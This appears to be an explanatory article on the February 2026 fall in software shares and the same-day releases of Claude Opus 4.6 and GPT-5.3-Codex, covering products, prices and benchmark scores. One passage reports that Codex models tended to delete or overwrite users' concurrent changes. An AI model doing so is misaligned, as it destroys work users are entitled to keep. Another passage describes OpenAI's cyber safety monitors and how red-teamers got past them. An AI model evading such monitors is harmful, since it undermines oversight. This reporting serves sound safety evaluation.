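# Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and the February 2026 fall in software shares

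## Enterprise software and the share falls before 5 February 2026

On 5 February 2026 two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, released new models that write software, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, within minutes of each other. Investors had already been selling shares in software companies for months, and that week the selling became known as the "SaaSpocalypse". On its best-known day, Tuesday 3 February, companies that sell legal information lost about a seventh of their market value. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two days later, so it could not have caused that fall, although later writers often blame it. Anthropic had released something else on Friday 30 January.

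### How companies sell business software

Enterprise software is what organisations use to track customers, pay staff, keep accounts and pass requests between departments. Most of it is now sold as software as a service (SaaS), which means the maker runs the program and customers rent it over the internet by subscription. Pricing is usually per seat, with a fixed fee for each employee who uses the software. In *The Other Bubble*, a hostile 2024 essay on the industry, the technology writer Ed Zitron gave the example of Tableau, Salesforce's program for charting data, which cost $15 a month for a user who only looked at charts and $75 for one who wanted every feature. At the higher price, a customer with 1,000 users pays $900,000 a year, and the bill rises and falls with its headcount.

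Investors had good reasons to like this. As Capital Brief put it, the maker builds the product once, and serving one more customer costs almost nothing. Customers renew, so the maker can predict much of next year's revenue, and they buy more seats as they hire. The industry tracks this with net revenue retention, which is what a seller now earns from the customers it had a year ago, after extra purchases, cancellations and cuts, as a percentage of what it earned from them then. If the figure is above 100%, revenue grows even without new customers.

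Customers also find it hard to switch vendors. A company's main programs are often its systems of record, meaning they hold its authoritative data on customers, payroll or accounts. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* described switching as expensive and risky for a large firm.

The price of such a share therefore depends heavily on revenue many years away. In a textbook formula, a company is worth C / (r − g), where C is the amount it will pay its owners next year, g is the rate at which that payment grows for ever, and r is the return investors want. If r is 10% and g is 5%, the company is worth 20 times next year's payment. If g falls to 3%, it is worth about 14 times that payment, a fall of 29%, even though next year's payment is unchanged. Real valuations are messier, but the formula shows how a software share can drop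 steeply in a week when the company has reported nothing wrong.

Shares in two kinds of company fell together in February. Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday sell applications for managing customers, for routing and automating internal tasks, and for personnel and finance. Thomson Reuters, RELX and FactSet mainly sell information. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, RELX owns its rival LexisNexis, and FactSet supplies financial data to banks and fund managers. An information seller's main protection is its ownership or control of material its customers need. In October 2025, the chief executive of London Stock Exchange Group, another large data seller, said, "AI cannot replicate or replace our real-time data." Osipovich and Dummett recalled the remark after the falls in *AI Threatens a Wall Street Cash Cow*.

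The two overlap, because information sellers have built applications on top of their databases. Thomson Reuters, for example, has CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) described this kind of workflow software as a major focus of the company's growth.

### Language models and coding agents

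A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. By predicting one piece after another, it can answer a question, draft a letter or write computer code. These pieces are called tokens, and on average they are somewhat shorter than an English word. AI companies measure most things in tokens, including their prices.

A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. The user's instructions, any files the model has opened and its own earlier output all have to fit in it. A large company's software can contain far more text than fits in any context window, so when programming, the model has to work on it in parts.

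A coding agent is a model that carries out programming tasks over many steps with little human help. It reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. Anthropic's coding agent is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. "Vibe coding" is the popular term for making software with an agent by describing what one wants in ordinary language, sometimes without being able to program.

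Agents that can run code and type commands can do nearly anything on a computer, not just programming. For this reason the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a tool for developers. Anthropic had noticed customers using Claude Code for other work, and so it made Claude Cowork.

### A weak sector in January

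On 12 January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work built on the same foundations as Claude Code. The user gives it access to a folder and sets a task, and Claude makes a plan and carries it out, reading, editing and creating files. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) gives modest examples: sorting a downloads folder, turning screenshots into an expense spreadsheet, and drafting a report from scattered notes. At first only subscribers to Anthropic's most expensive individual plans could use it, and only on Macs. Anthropic opened it to cheaper individual plans on 16 January and to company plans a week later.

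Software shares were already declining before Cowork's launch, and they fell further after it. By 18 January SaaS shares had lost 15% since the start of the year and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had just had its worst week since 2022, according to Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026). The price of the iShares Expanded Tech-Software fund (IGV, hereafter "the software fund"), the usual gauge of American software shares, had peaked in September 2025. By 2 February it had fallen by nearly a quarter, according to Osipovich and Dummett.

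Some of the weakness had little to do with AI. The Economist attributed the industry's slower growth mainly to the economy. Companies bought a lot of software during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap and staff were at home, but higher interest rates and uncertainty then made them more cautious about spending. Annual growth in American business investment in software fell from 12% in 2021–22 to 8% in 2024. Zitron had already listed Salesforce, ServiceNow, Workday and Atlassian among the companies with slowing revenue in 2024, when, in his view, AI products were mostly chatbots that nobody needed.

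AI gave investors a reason to think the slowdown might be permanent. They worried that customers would build their own programs, that new competitors would appear, and that companies with fewer employees would pay for fewer seats. Investors already had these worries when a series of companies reported results in the last days of January.

On Thursday 29 January the German software maker SAP fell 15.2% after reporting disappointing growth in its backlog of cloud contracts. Microsoft fell 10% after reporting slower growth in cloud computing. ServiceNow also fell 10%, even though its quarterly results and its forecast both beat analysts' expectations. The software fund lost 5.4% that day, which left it about 22% below its recent high, according to CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear*. For January as a whole it lost 15%, its worst month since October 2008.

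All of this happened before the plug-ins existed. The software fund fell more on 29 January than on 3 February, when it lost 4.6%. Part of the difference is due to Microsoft, which has a large weight in most measures of the sector and fell much less on 3 February.

### The plug-ins of 30 January

On Friday 30 January Anthropic added plug-ins to Cowork. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* described a plug-in as a bundle of instructions, commands and links to other programs that fits Claude to a particular job. A sales plug-in might connect Claude to the company's customer records, describe how the company sells, and add a command for researching a prospect. Anthropic published eleven plug-ins as open source, free for anyone to copy and alter. Ten covered sales, finance, marketing, customer support, data analysis, product management, biology research, document search, personal productivity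 and legal work, and the eleventh was for making more plug-ins.

The legal plugin was for in-house lawyers. A user uploads a contract and tells Claude which side the company is on. Claude then compares each clause with a "playbook", a file in which the company has written down which terms it wants, which it will tolerate and which need a senior lawyer. In the sample playbook in Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the preferred cap on each side's liability is twelve months of fees, anything from six to twenty-four months is acceptable, and a contract with no cap goes to a senior lawyer. Claude marks clauses green, yellow or red and proposes new wording for the yellow and red ones. Other commands sort incoming non-disclosure agreements by the same colours, prepare briefings and fill in standard replies.

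Anthropic warned that the plug-in did not give legal advice and that licensed attorneys should review its analysis before anyone relied on it for a legal decision.

Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies told Goodman in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* that the plug-in was "effectively a set of prompts" that would work with any language model. It did not search case law, and Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* pointed out that it did not touch legal research, the core of the Thomson Reuters and RELX legal businesses. It did resemble the newer workflow software that Thomson Reuters was counting on for growth.

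### The falls of 3 and 4 February

The plug-ins were public for a full trading day before the market reacted strongly. The trade site Artificial Lawyer covered the legal plug-in on the morning of Monday 2 February, according to its article *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026). The large falls came on Tuesday, first in London and Amsterdam, where RELX and the Dutch legal and professional information publisher Wolters Kluwer trade, and then in North America.

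Thomson Reuters shares closed nearly 16% down, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). Some reports give larger figures, such as the "nearly 18%" in Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), because reporters took them while the market was open. Shares in application companies also fell, though mostly by less, according to figures in Lee and Salve's *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption* (2026).

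| Company | Main business | Fall on 3 February | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% | Reuters |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal and professional information | nearly 16% | Reuters |
| RELX | Legal and scientific information | 14% | Reuters |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and professional information | about 13% | Reuters |
| London Stock Exchange Group | Financial data, stock exchange | nearly 13% | Reuters |
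| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | nearly 11% | Lee and Salve |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% | Reuters |
| Salesforce | Customer-management software | about 7% | Lee and Salve |
| ServiceNow | Workflow software | nearly 7% | Lee and Salve |

Reinicke, Easton and Ren reported in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* that a basket of American software shares that Goldman Sachs tracks lost 6%, its biggest one-day fall since April 2025, and that the software fund fell for a sixth day running. The selling spread to investment firms that lend to software companies or own them.

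The order of events is decent evidence that the legal plug-in set off Tuesday's selling. Legal and data companies fell first, the biggest losers in the table sell to people with legal problems, and no other news that day explains why those companies in particular fell so far. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the sector, because the software fund had already fallen on each of the five previous trading days and a tool for checking contracts does not directly threaten Intuit's tax software.

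The plug-in was a small product, but it mattered because Anthropic also made the underlying model. Start-ups such as Harvey and Legora had been selling AI tools to lawyers for some time, and Legora itself relied on Anthropic's model. Morningstar called the plug-in the first direct push into legal technology by a major model maker. Investors then began to fear what Anthropic might release next. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) quotes a note in which the KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader warned that Anthropic might move from legal work into sales, marketing or finance. The article also notes that Salesforce and ServiceNow had neither missed their earnings targets nor told investors that they were losing customers to AI.

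On Wednesday 4 February the selling moved through Asia, where the Japanese IT company TIS lost almost 16% and the Indian outsourcing firms Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services about 7% each. In New York it slowed. The S&P 500 software and services index, which had dropped nearly 4% on Tuesday, slipped another 0.73%, and Thomson Reuters gained nearly 2%. That left the index 26% below its October peak on the evening before the two new models appeared. (Estimates of the money lost run from $285 billion to almost $1 trillion, but they cover different days and different groups of companies.)

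The mistaken link to Claude Opus 4.6 is easy to understand, because Anthropic uses the name Claude for both its models and the products that run on them. On 6 February, Fortune published *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026), a story about the new model. The story correctly describes the plug-ins and the share falls as coming first and the model days later, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily connect the new model to the falls. On 3 February, Anthropic's newest model was still Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

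### The word "SaaSpocalypse"

Jeffrey Favuzza, who worked on the share-trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, made the word "SaaSpocalypse" famous. "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse,'" he told Bloomberg for *‘Get Me Out’*, a story published as the selling began on 3 February. He said clients were selling without regard to price. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an account from later that month, credits him with naming the event. In April, Jacobides and Puntoni (2026), two business-school professors, wrote that the word had entered the business lexicon.

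He probably did not invent the word, since the web address of Zitron's 2024 essay already contains it. A columnist in Financial Mail (2026), a South African magazine, dated it to 2022, when shares that had soared in the pandemic collapsed, but gave no example from that year. The columnist may have been thinking of "SaaSacre", a pun that circulated in 2022 and that Abrams (2022) used that April in *The ‘SaaSacre’ May Be Slowing*.

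## What Anthropic and OpenAI released on 5 February 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on Thursday 5 February, two days after the steepest falls in legal and data shares. The models were upgrades of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and both companies presented them as tools for general office work as well as programming. The companies' announcements are good evidence of the models' features, prices and availability, but weaker evidence of how well the models worked, because each company chose which results to publish.

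That morning, OpenAI also launched Frontier, a platform for companies that want to run many AI agents. Of the three products, it was the closest to the business of companies such as Salesforce.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 works for longer

A coding agent on a long job fills its context window and then has to stop or drop some of the text in it. Models also tend to get worse at using that text as the window fills up, a problem called "context rot". Anthropic announced several features that deal with these limits.

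The simplest change was a larger context window, which let Opus 4.6 take in 1 million tokens at once instead of the 200,000 customers had been working with. At launch the feature was in beta, so Anthropic was still testing it with customers. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, published in March, described the window as room for an entire codebase or thousands of pages of contracts. Opus 4.6 could also write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, so developers did not have to request a long document or a large piece of code in parts.

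Compaction lets Claude continue jobs that outgrow its context window. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, when the conversation passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), Claude writes a summary of the work so far. By default, Claude is instructed to include the state of the task, the next steps and anything it has learned. The summary replaces the older text, and Claude continues working. This can happen repeatedly, so a job can run to many times the length of the window.

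Compaction's summaries lose detail, however. One customer whom Anthropic quoted in March described searching through databases and source code with Claude Code until compaction set in: "Details vanish. You're debugging in circles." A large window is to some extent an alternative to compaction, since it keeps everything but costs more. At the standard threshold, compaction starts long before a million tokens, so a developer who wants the whole window has to raise the threshold.

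With adaptive thinking, the model adjusts how much it reasons to suit the problem. An agent on a long job takes many routine steps, such as opening a file, and reasoning at length before each one would waste time and money. Earlier Claude models could write out their reasoning before answering, which Anthropic calls extended thinking, but developers could only switch this on or off. Developers can now raise or lower the amount of reasoning with four effort levels: low, medium, high and max.

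Opus 4.6's default effort level was high, and Anthropic warned that the model could spend too long on simple problems at this level. It advised customers who noticed this to switch to medium. InfoQ's *Claude Opus 4.6 Introduces Adaptive Reasoning and Context Compaction for Long-Running Agents* (2026) also presented the new controls as a remedy for overthinking. The later Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and always has adaptive thinking on, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

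Agent teams, a feature of Claude Code, divide a job among several copies of Claude. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that one copy acts as the lead, splitting the job into tasks and starting the other copies, called teammates. The tasks go on a shared list, where each is pending, in progress or completed. A teammate that finishes one task can take the next, unless that task depends on unfinished work. A file lock prevents two teammates from taking the same task. Teammates can also message each other.

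Each teammate has its own context window, so a team can work with far more text than one copy could, but it also uses far more tokens. Anthropic recommended teams for work that involves a lot of reading and splits into independent parts, such as reviewing a codebase, and a single agent for work in which each step depends on the last. An Anthropic spokesperson gave VentureBeat the example of one agent working on a program's user interface while another handles the move to a new system. The feature was a "research preview" in February, and in October 2026 it was still experimental and off by default.

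### Prices and the cost of a long prompt

Claude subscribers pay a fixed fee, while developers who connect their own programs to Claude through Anthropic's application programming interface (API) pay by the token. Opus 4.6 cost developers the same as Opus 4.5, at $5 per million tokens of input (the text sent to the model) and $25 per million tokens of output (the text it writes). For prompts longer than 200,000 tokens, the prices rose to $10 and $37.50. The higher prices applied to the whole request, including the first 200,000 tokens, according to Claude CLI Mastery, an independent user guide.

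A prompt of 800,000 tokens therefore cost $8 (0.8 × $10), and an answer of 10,000 tokens added about 38 cents. At the ordinary prices, the same exchange would have cost $4.25.

An agent's costs grow quickly because the program sends the conversation to the model again at every step. Fifty steps with 800,000 tokens of context each would cost $400 for input alone. Anthropic charges much less for text it has stored from an earlier request. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives that price as $1 per million tokens for long prompts, plus a charge for storage. With stored text, the fifty steps would cost about $47, excluding storage and output.

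On 13 March Anthropic dropped the surcharge for long prompts, which cut the cost of the 800,000-token prompt from $8 to $4. This surprised Willison (2026), because OpenAI and Google were still charging extra for long prompts.

Opus 4.6 was available immediately on Anthropic's website, through its API and on the major cloud platforms. The *Reasons More* article lists it as included in the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise subscriptions. Many people who tried it on the first day did not have its best-known new feature, the million-token window, because Anthropic offered that only on its own developer platform and, according to Claude CLI Mastery, only to organisations in a high usage tier or with specially agreed limits. Claude Code users needed to buy extra usage to get it.

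### Excel, PowerPoint and financial work

Anthropic emphasized office work and listed running financial analyses first among the everyday tasks Opus 4.6 could do. It said the model led the industry in finance, coding and search. It also updated Claude in Excel, an add-in for Microsoft's spreadsheet program. The updated add-in could plan before acting, make several changes in one go and work out on its own how to organize messy data.

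Anthropic released a new product, Claude in PowerPoint, as a preview for Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers. It reads the layouts and fonts of a company's template so that new slides match the old ones. Anthropic suggested that users analyse data with Claude in Excel and then present the results with Claude in PowerPoint. Analysts at banks and fund managers do a lot of this work, and they are also FactSet's customers.

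Both tools run inside Microsoft's programs, so their users still need Excel and PowerPoint. VentureBeat found the arrangement unusual because Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Microsoft runs a marketplace for add-ins, which any developer can build.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex combined two separate lines of OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-Codex for programming and GPT-5.2 for general reasoning and professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) also reported that the new model ran 25% faster for Codex users because OpenAI had improved the computer systems that run it. At that speed, output that used to take an hour takes 48 minutes. The gain for a whole job is smaller if the agent spends much of its time waiting for tests or other programs.

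The main new feature was steering, which lets the user ask questions, discuss the approach or change the instructions while GPT-5.3-Codex works, without the model losing its context. The model also gives frequent updates during the task. With many coding agents, the user finds out only at the end whether the agent understood the request. Steering is most useful on long jobs, where an early misunderstanding can otherwise spoil hours of work. Users switched it on in the settings of the Codex desktop app.

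A person and an agent working at the same time can also get in each other's way. In its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to try to delete or overwrite things when they came across changes the user had made in the meantime. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting changes, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone.

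OpenAI wrote that Codex could now do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer", including writing product plans, editing marketing text, studying users, making slides and analysing spreadsheets. OpenAI's own test of office tasks only partly supports this broad claim, because GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2. The change was that one agent could now do this work and also write software. OpenAI reported much larger gains in operating a desktop computer by sight. It also said that its staff had used early versions of the model to help develop it.

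Anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan could use GPT-5.3-Codex immediately in the desktop app, on the web, from the command line or in a code editor. The model was not available through the API at launch, so it had no price per token. OpenAI wrote that it was working to "safely enable API access soon". The word "safely" suggests that the delay was related to the model's cybersecurity rating.

### The "High" cybersecurity rating

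OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules on dangerous capabilities. The framework bars the company from releasing a model rated "high" until it has safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity and the first it had directly trained to find software flaws. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, which it could do by carrying out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.

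OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this was "our first model that hits 'high'", but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and could not rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs: professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. In the network test it passed 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

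However, OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks were tidier and less well defended than real ones. The model also solved none of the multi-stage exercises in a separate test by the security firm Irregular.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as for help stealing passwords. An automated monitor picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second one rates how dangerous they are. OpenAI can pass risky requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and it keeps a record of violations for each account. People who often use the riskier functions for legitimate security work must prove their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

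Testers got past some of these layers. In 1,375 hours of attacks on the second monitor, they found six methods that worked on all six test requests. The British government's AI Security Institute took only about ten hours to develop a method that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing partly that it could still detect and ban people who broke through. The monitor also raises false alarms. In a set of deliberately difficult examples, more than 60% of the user prompts it flagged did not belong in the dangerous categories, so a programmer with an innocent question about security could end up with the weaker model.

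Anthropic also reported that its new model was better at cybersecurity tasks. The company added six "probes" to detect harmful responses and said it might later block abuse in real time. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic made its model available through its API on the first day.

### How the two releases compared

Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) concluded on the day of the releases that both companies were aiming at more kinds of work and at teams of agents. The designs had much in common. GPT-5.3-Codex also used compaction, as GPT-5.2-Codex had, and the Codex desktop app let a user manage several agents at once. Anthropic put more emphasis on how much text its model could handle and how long it could work alone, while OpenAI put more on how a person could supervise the model as it worked.

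| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Long jobs | Million-token window (beta), compaction | Compaction |
| User's control | Four effort levels; user can take over any agent in a team | User can redirect the model during a task |
| Several agents | Agent teams in Claude Code (preview) | Parallel agents in the Codex app |
| Office work | Claude Cowork, Excel, PowerPoint (preview) | Through Codex |
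| Subscribers with access | Pro, Max, Team, Enterprise | Paid ChatGPT plans |
| API on 5 February | Yes, and on major cloud platforms | No |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $5 and $25; $10 and $37.50 for long prompts | None at launch |

API access was the most important difference for software companies. A company such as Salesforce or Thomson Reuters could build Opus 4.6 into its products for customers that day. It could give GPT-5.3-Codex to its own programmers, but could not yet build it into those products.

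### The race to launch

The two companies had been competing openly all week. On Monday 2 February OpenAI released the Codex desktop app, a direct competitor to Claude Code, and said more than a million developers had used Codex in the past month. Both companies wanted business customers. In an Andreessen Horowitz survey cited by VentureBeat, about 77% of companies were using OpenAI's models in their operations in January, and about 40% were using Anthropic's, up from almost none in March 2024.

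The two companies were also preparing rival advertisements for the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, on Sunday 8 February. Anthropic's mocked OpenAI's decision to test advertising in ChatGPT, with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman called the advertisements "funny" but "clearly dishonest" and accused Anthropic of selling "an expensive product to rich people". Fortune (2026) saw this as the point where a fairly restrained contest over model performance became a fight over brand and trust. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) pointed out that OpenAI used its own Super Bowl advertisement to promote the Codex app rather than ChatGPT. That choice shows how important coding agents had become to a company most people knew for its chatbot.

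The models then appeared within minutes of each other. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* described the launches as "synchronized". According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, both companies had planned to launch at the same time, and Anthropic moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. The planned time was reportedly 10 a.m. in California. Neither company mentioned a shared time in its announcement, so this account depends on press reports. Some reports put the launches on Wednesday, but OpenAI dated its announcement 5 February, which was a Thursday.

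The timing of the announcements helps show which of them could have moved share prices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Platform to Help Companies Deploy ‘AI Coworkers’* (2026) appeared at 9 a.m. New York time, half an hour before the stock market opened, as did Sharon Goldman's report for Fortune, *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (2026). If the reported times are right, Opus 4.6 came out at 12:45 p.m. and GPT-5.3-Codex at about 1 p.m., more than three hours after trading began. Investors who sold software shares that morning could have been reacting to Frontier, but were very unlikely to be reacting to the two models, which had not yet been announced.

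### OpenAI Frontier

Frontier lets a large company build AI agents, connect them to its existing software and manage them in one place. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said most companies still lacked "a simple way to unleash the power of agents as teammates", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026).

OpenAI's Frontier platform links a company's customer records, data stores, support requests and internal programs, so that all its agents work from the same information. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, much like an employee's account, and managers can check the quality of its work. The agents can come from OpenAI, the customer or another supplier. OpenAI (2026) also offered to send its own engineers to help customers deploy agents.

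OpenAI first opened the platform to a limited set of customers, with wider access to follow over the next few months. The first customers included HP, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber, as well as Intuit and Oracle, which sell business software themselves. Harvey, the legal AI start-up, was one of a small group of partners that agreed to work closely with OpenAI on the platform.

Frontier does not replace a system of record, and OpenAI promised that customers could keep their data and existing applications where they were. The threat to software companies was less direct, and Goldman used Salesforce as an example. If an agent can do sales work without a person logging in to Salesforce, the customer has less reason to pay for each person's seat.

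Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company wanted to work with established software makers, and that Frontier could become a way for some of them to reach large customers. That argument was harder to make to Salesforce, which had staked much of its future on Agentforce, its own platform for building agents inside its customer-management software. Microsoft was selling similar agents for its office programs. Both companies were counting on customers wanting agents inside the software that already held their data, while OpenAI was offering a single layer on top of all that software.

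## Benchmark scores and outside tests of the two models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Anthropic and OpenAI both published benchmark scores with their new models on 5 February, but their main results tables share only two tests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld-Verified.

The companies ran most of these tests themselves. Outside organisations ran a few before the launch, and METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published estimates for both models on 20 February. Investors who traded on 5 and 6 February therefore had to rely mainly on the companies' own figures.

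### Terminal-Bench and the effect of the harness

Terminal-Bench 2.0, developed by researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, has 89 tasks that an agent must carry out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, gives that score as 65.4%. Minutes after the announcement, OpenAI published a score of 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The gap of 11.9 points equals about 11 of the 89 tasks.

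The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the companies probably used different harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called Terminus-2. It also ran OpenAI's older GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 57.5% with Terminus-2 and 64.7% with OpenAI's own Codex harness. Changing the harness alone raised that model's score by about 7 points.

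OpenAI did not name its harness in the announcement, but it probably used the Codex harness for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the 64.0% it reported for GPT-5.2-Codex is close to what Anthropic had measured with that harness. If GPT-5.3-Codex also lost 7 points in Terminus-2, it would score about 70%, still ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's lead was therefore probably real but smaller than it looked, although this correction is rough because a harness can help one model more than another.

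The same figures show how thin Anthropic's lead had been. With each company's preferred harness, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2-Codex by 0.7 points.

Scores also depend on the effort setting. Anthropic used "max" for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI used "xhigh" (extra-high) for GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.1% at medium effort with 23% fewer tokens, and 55.1% at low effort with 40% fewer. A customer who lowered the effort to save money would therefore get noticeably weaker performance than Anthropic announced.

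More effort does not always raise scores, though. On MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can find and use the right outside tools in a task with several steps, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at max. Anthropic put the lower figure, which was below Claude Opus 4.5's 62.3%, in its main table to avoid picking the flattering one.

### Uneven gains in programming and computer use

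GPT-5.3-Codex improved a great deal on some tests and hardly at all on others. The table uses OpenAI's own figures, all at extra-high effort.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix or extend existing software in four programming languages | 56.4% | 56.8% | +0.4 |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | Complete freelance programming jobs | 76.0% | 81.4% | +5.4 |
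| Capture the Flag | Solve hacking puzzles | 67.4% | 77.6% | +10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks in a terminal | 64.0% | 77.3% | +13.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer by sight | 38.2% | 64.7% | +26.5 |

SWE-Bench Pro is probably the closest of the five benchmarks to a company programmer's ordinary work, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored barely higher on it than its predecessor. The result was an industry high, as OpenAI said, but by less than half a point.

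Anthropic reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a related but easier test made up of 500 Python problems from real software projects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and its predecessor 80.9%. Neither company had therefore made much measurable progress on the best-known kind of programming benchmark. These tests judge a solution by whether the software passes automatic checks. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the projects' maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's checks, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

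OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can use a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. The tasks include editing documents, browsing the web and managing files, and Anthropic's runs allowed at most 100 actions per task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7%, close to the human score of about 72% and 8 points above GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 66.3%, also slightly above GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's largest gain, which was on this test, therefore mostly narrowed Anthropic's existing lead.

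Anthropic also ran tests that resemble the work business software supports, with very different results. In τ²-bench, from the AI company Sierra, the model acts as a customer-service agent that must follow company policy while helping a simulated customer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on telephone-company support and 91.9% on retail. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 98.2% and 88.9%.

OpenRCA is much harder than the simulated support calls, nearly all of which Claude Opus 4.6 could handle. The test has 335 cases of software failure from the real systems of a telecoms company, a bank and an online marketplace, with 68.5 gigabytes of logs and other measurements. The model must work out which component failed, when and why. Claude Opus 4.6 got the full answer in 117 cases (35%), up from 90 for its predecessor, and scored zero in 136.

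Claude Opus 4.6's biggest gain over Claude Opus 4.5 came on ARC-AGI-2, a test with little connection to office work. The model must infer the rule linking a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 69% on its private puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% and GPT-5.2 54.2%.

### Two tests of office work with similar names

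OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex on GDPval. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was 144 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, equivalent to a win rate of about 70%. The two figures measure different things, although the benchmark names and percentages are almost the same.

GDPval is OpenAI's own test of work tasks from 44 occupations, such as making a presentation or a spreadsheet. Judges compare the model's work with a human professional's, and OpenAI reports the share of comparisons the model won or tied.

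GDPval-AA is a version by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. It uses 220 of OpenAI's tasks and gives every model the same means of running commands and browsing the web. The comparison is between two models' answers to the same task, without a human professional's work, and the judging is blind. Artificial Analysis then turns the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If one model is D points ahead of another, its expected win rate is:

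1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For D = 144 this gives 1 / (1 + 0.44), so judges should prefer Claude Opus 4.6's work to GPT-5.2's about 70% of the time. The 190-point lead that Anthropic reported over Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 75%.

An Elo lead over another model doesn't measure how either model compares with human professionals. One could be 144 points ahead even if both did worse than the professionals. OpenAI also counted ties as successes in its figure and gave its model custom "skills", which are extra instructions for this kind of task.

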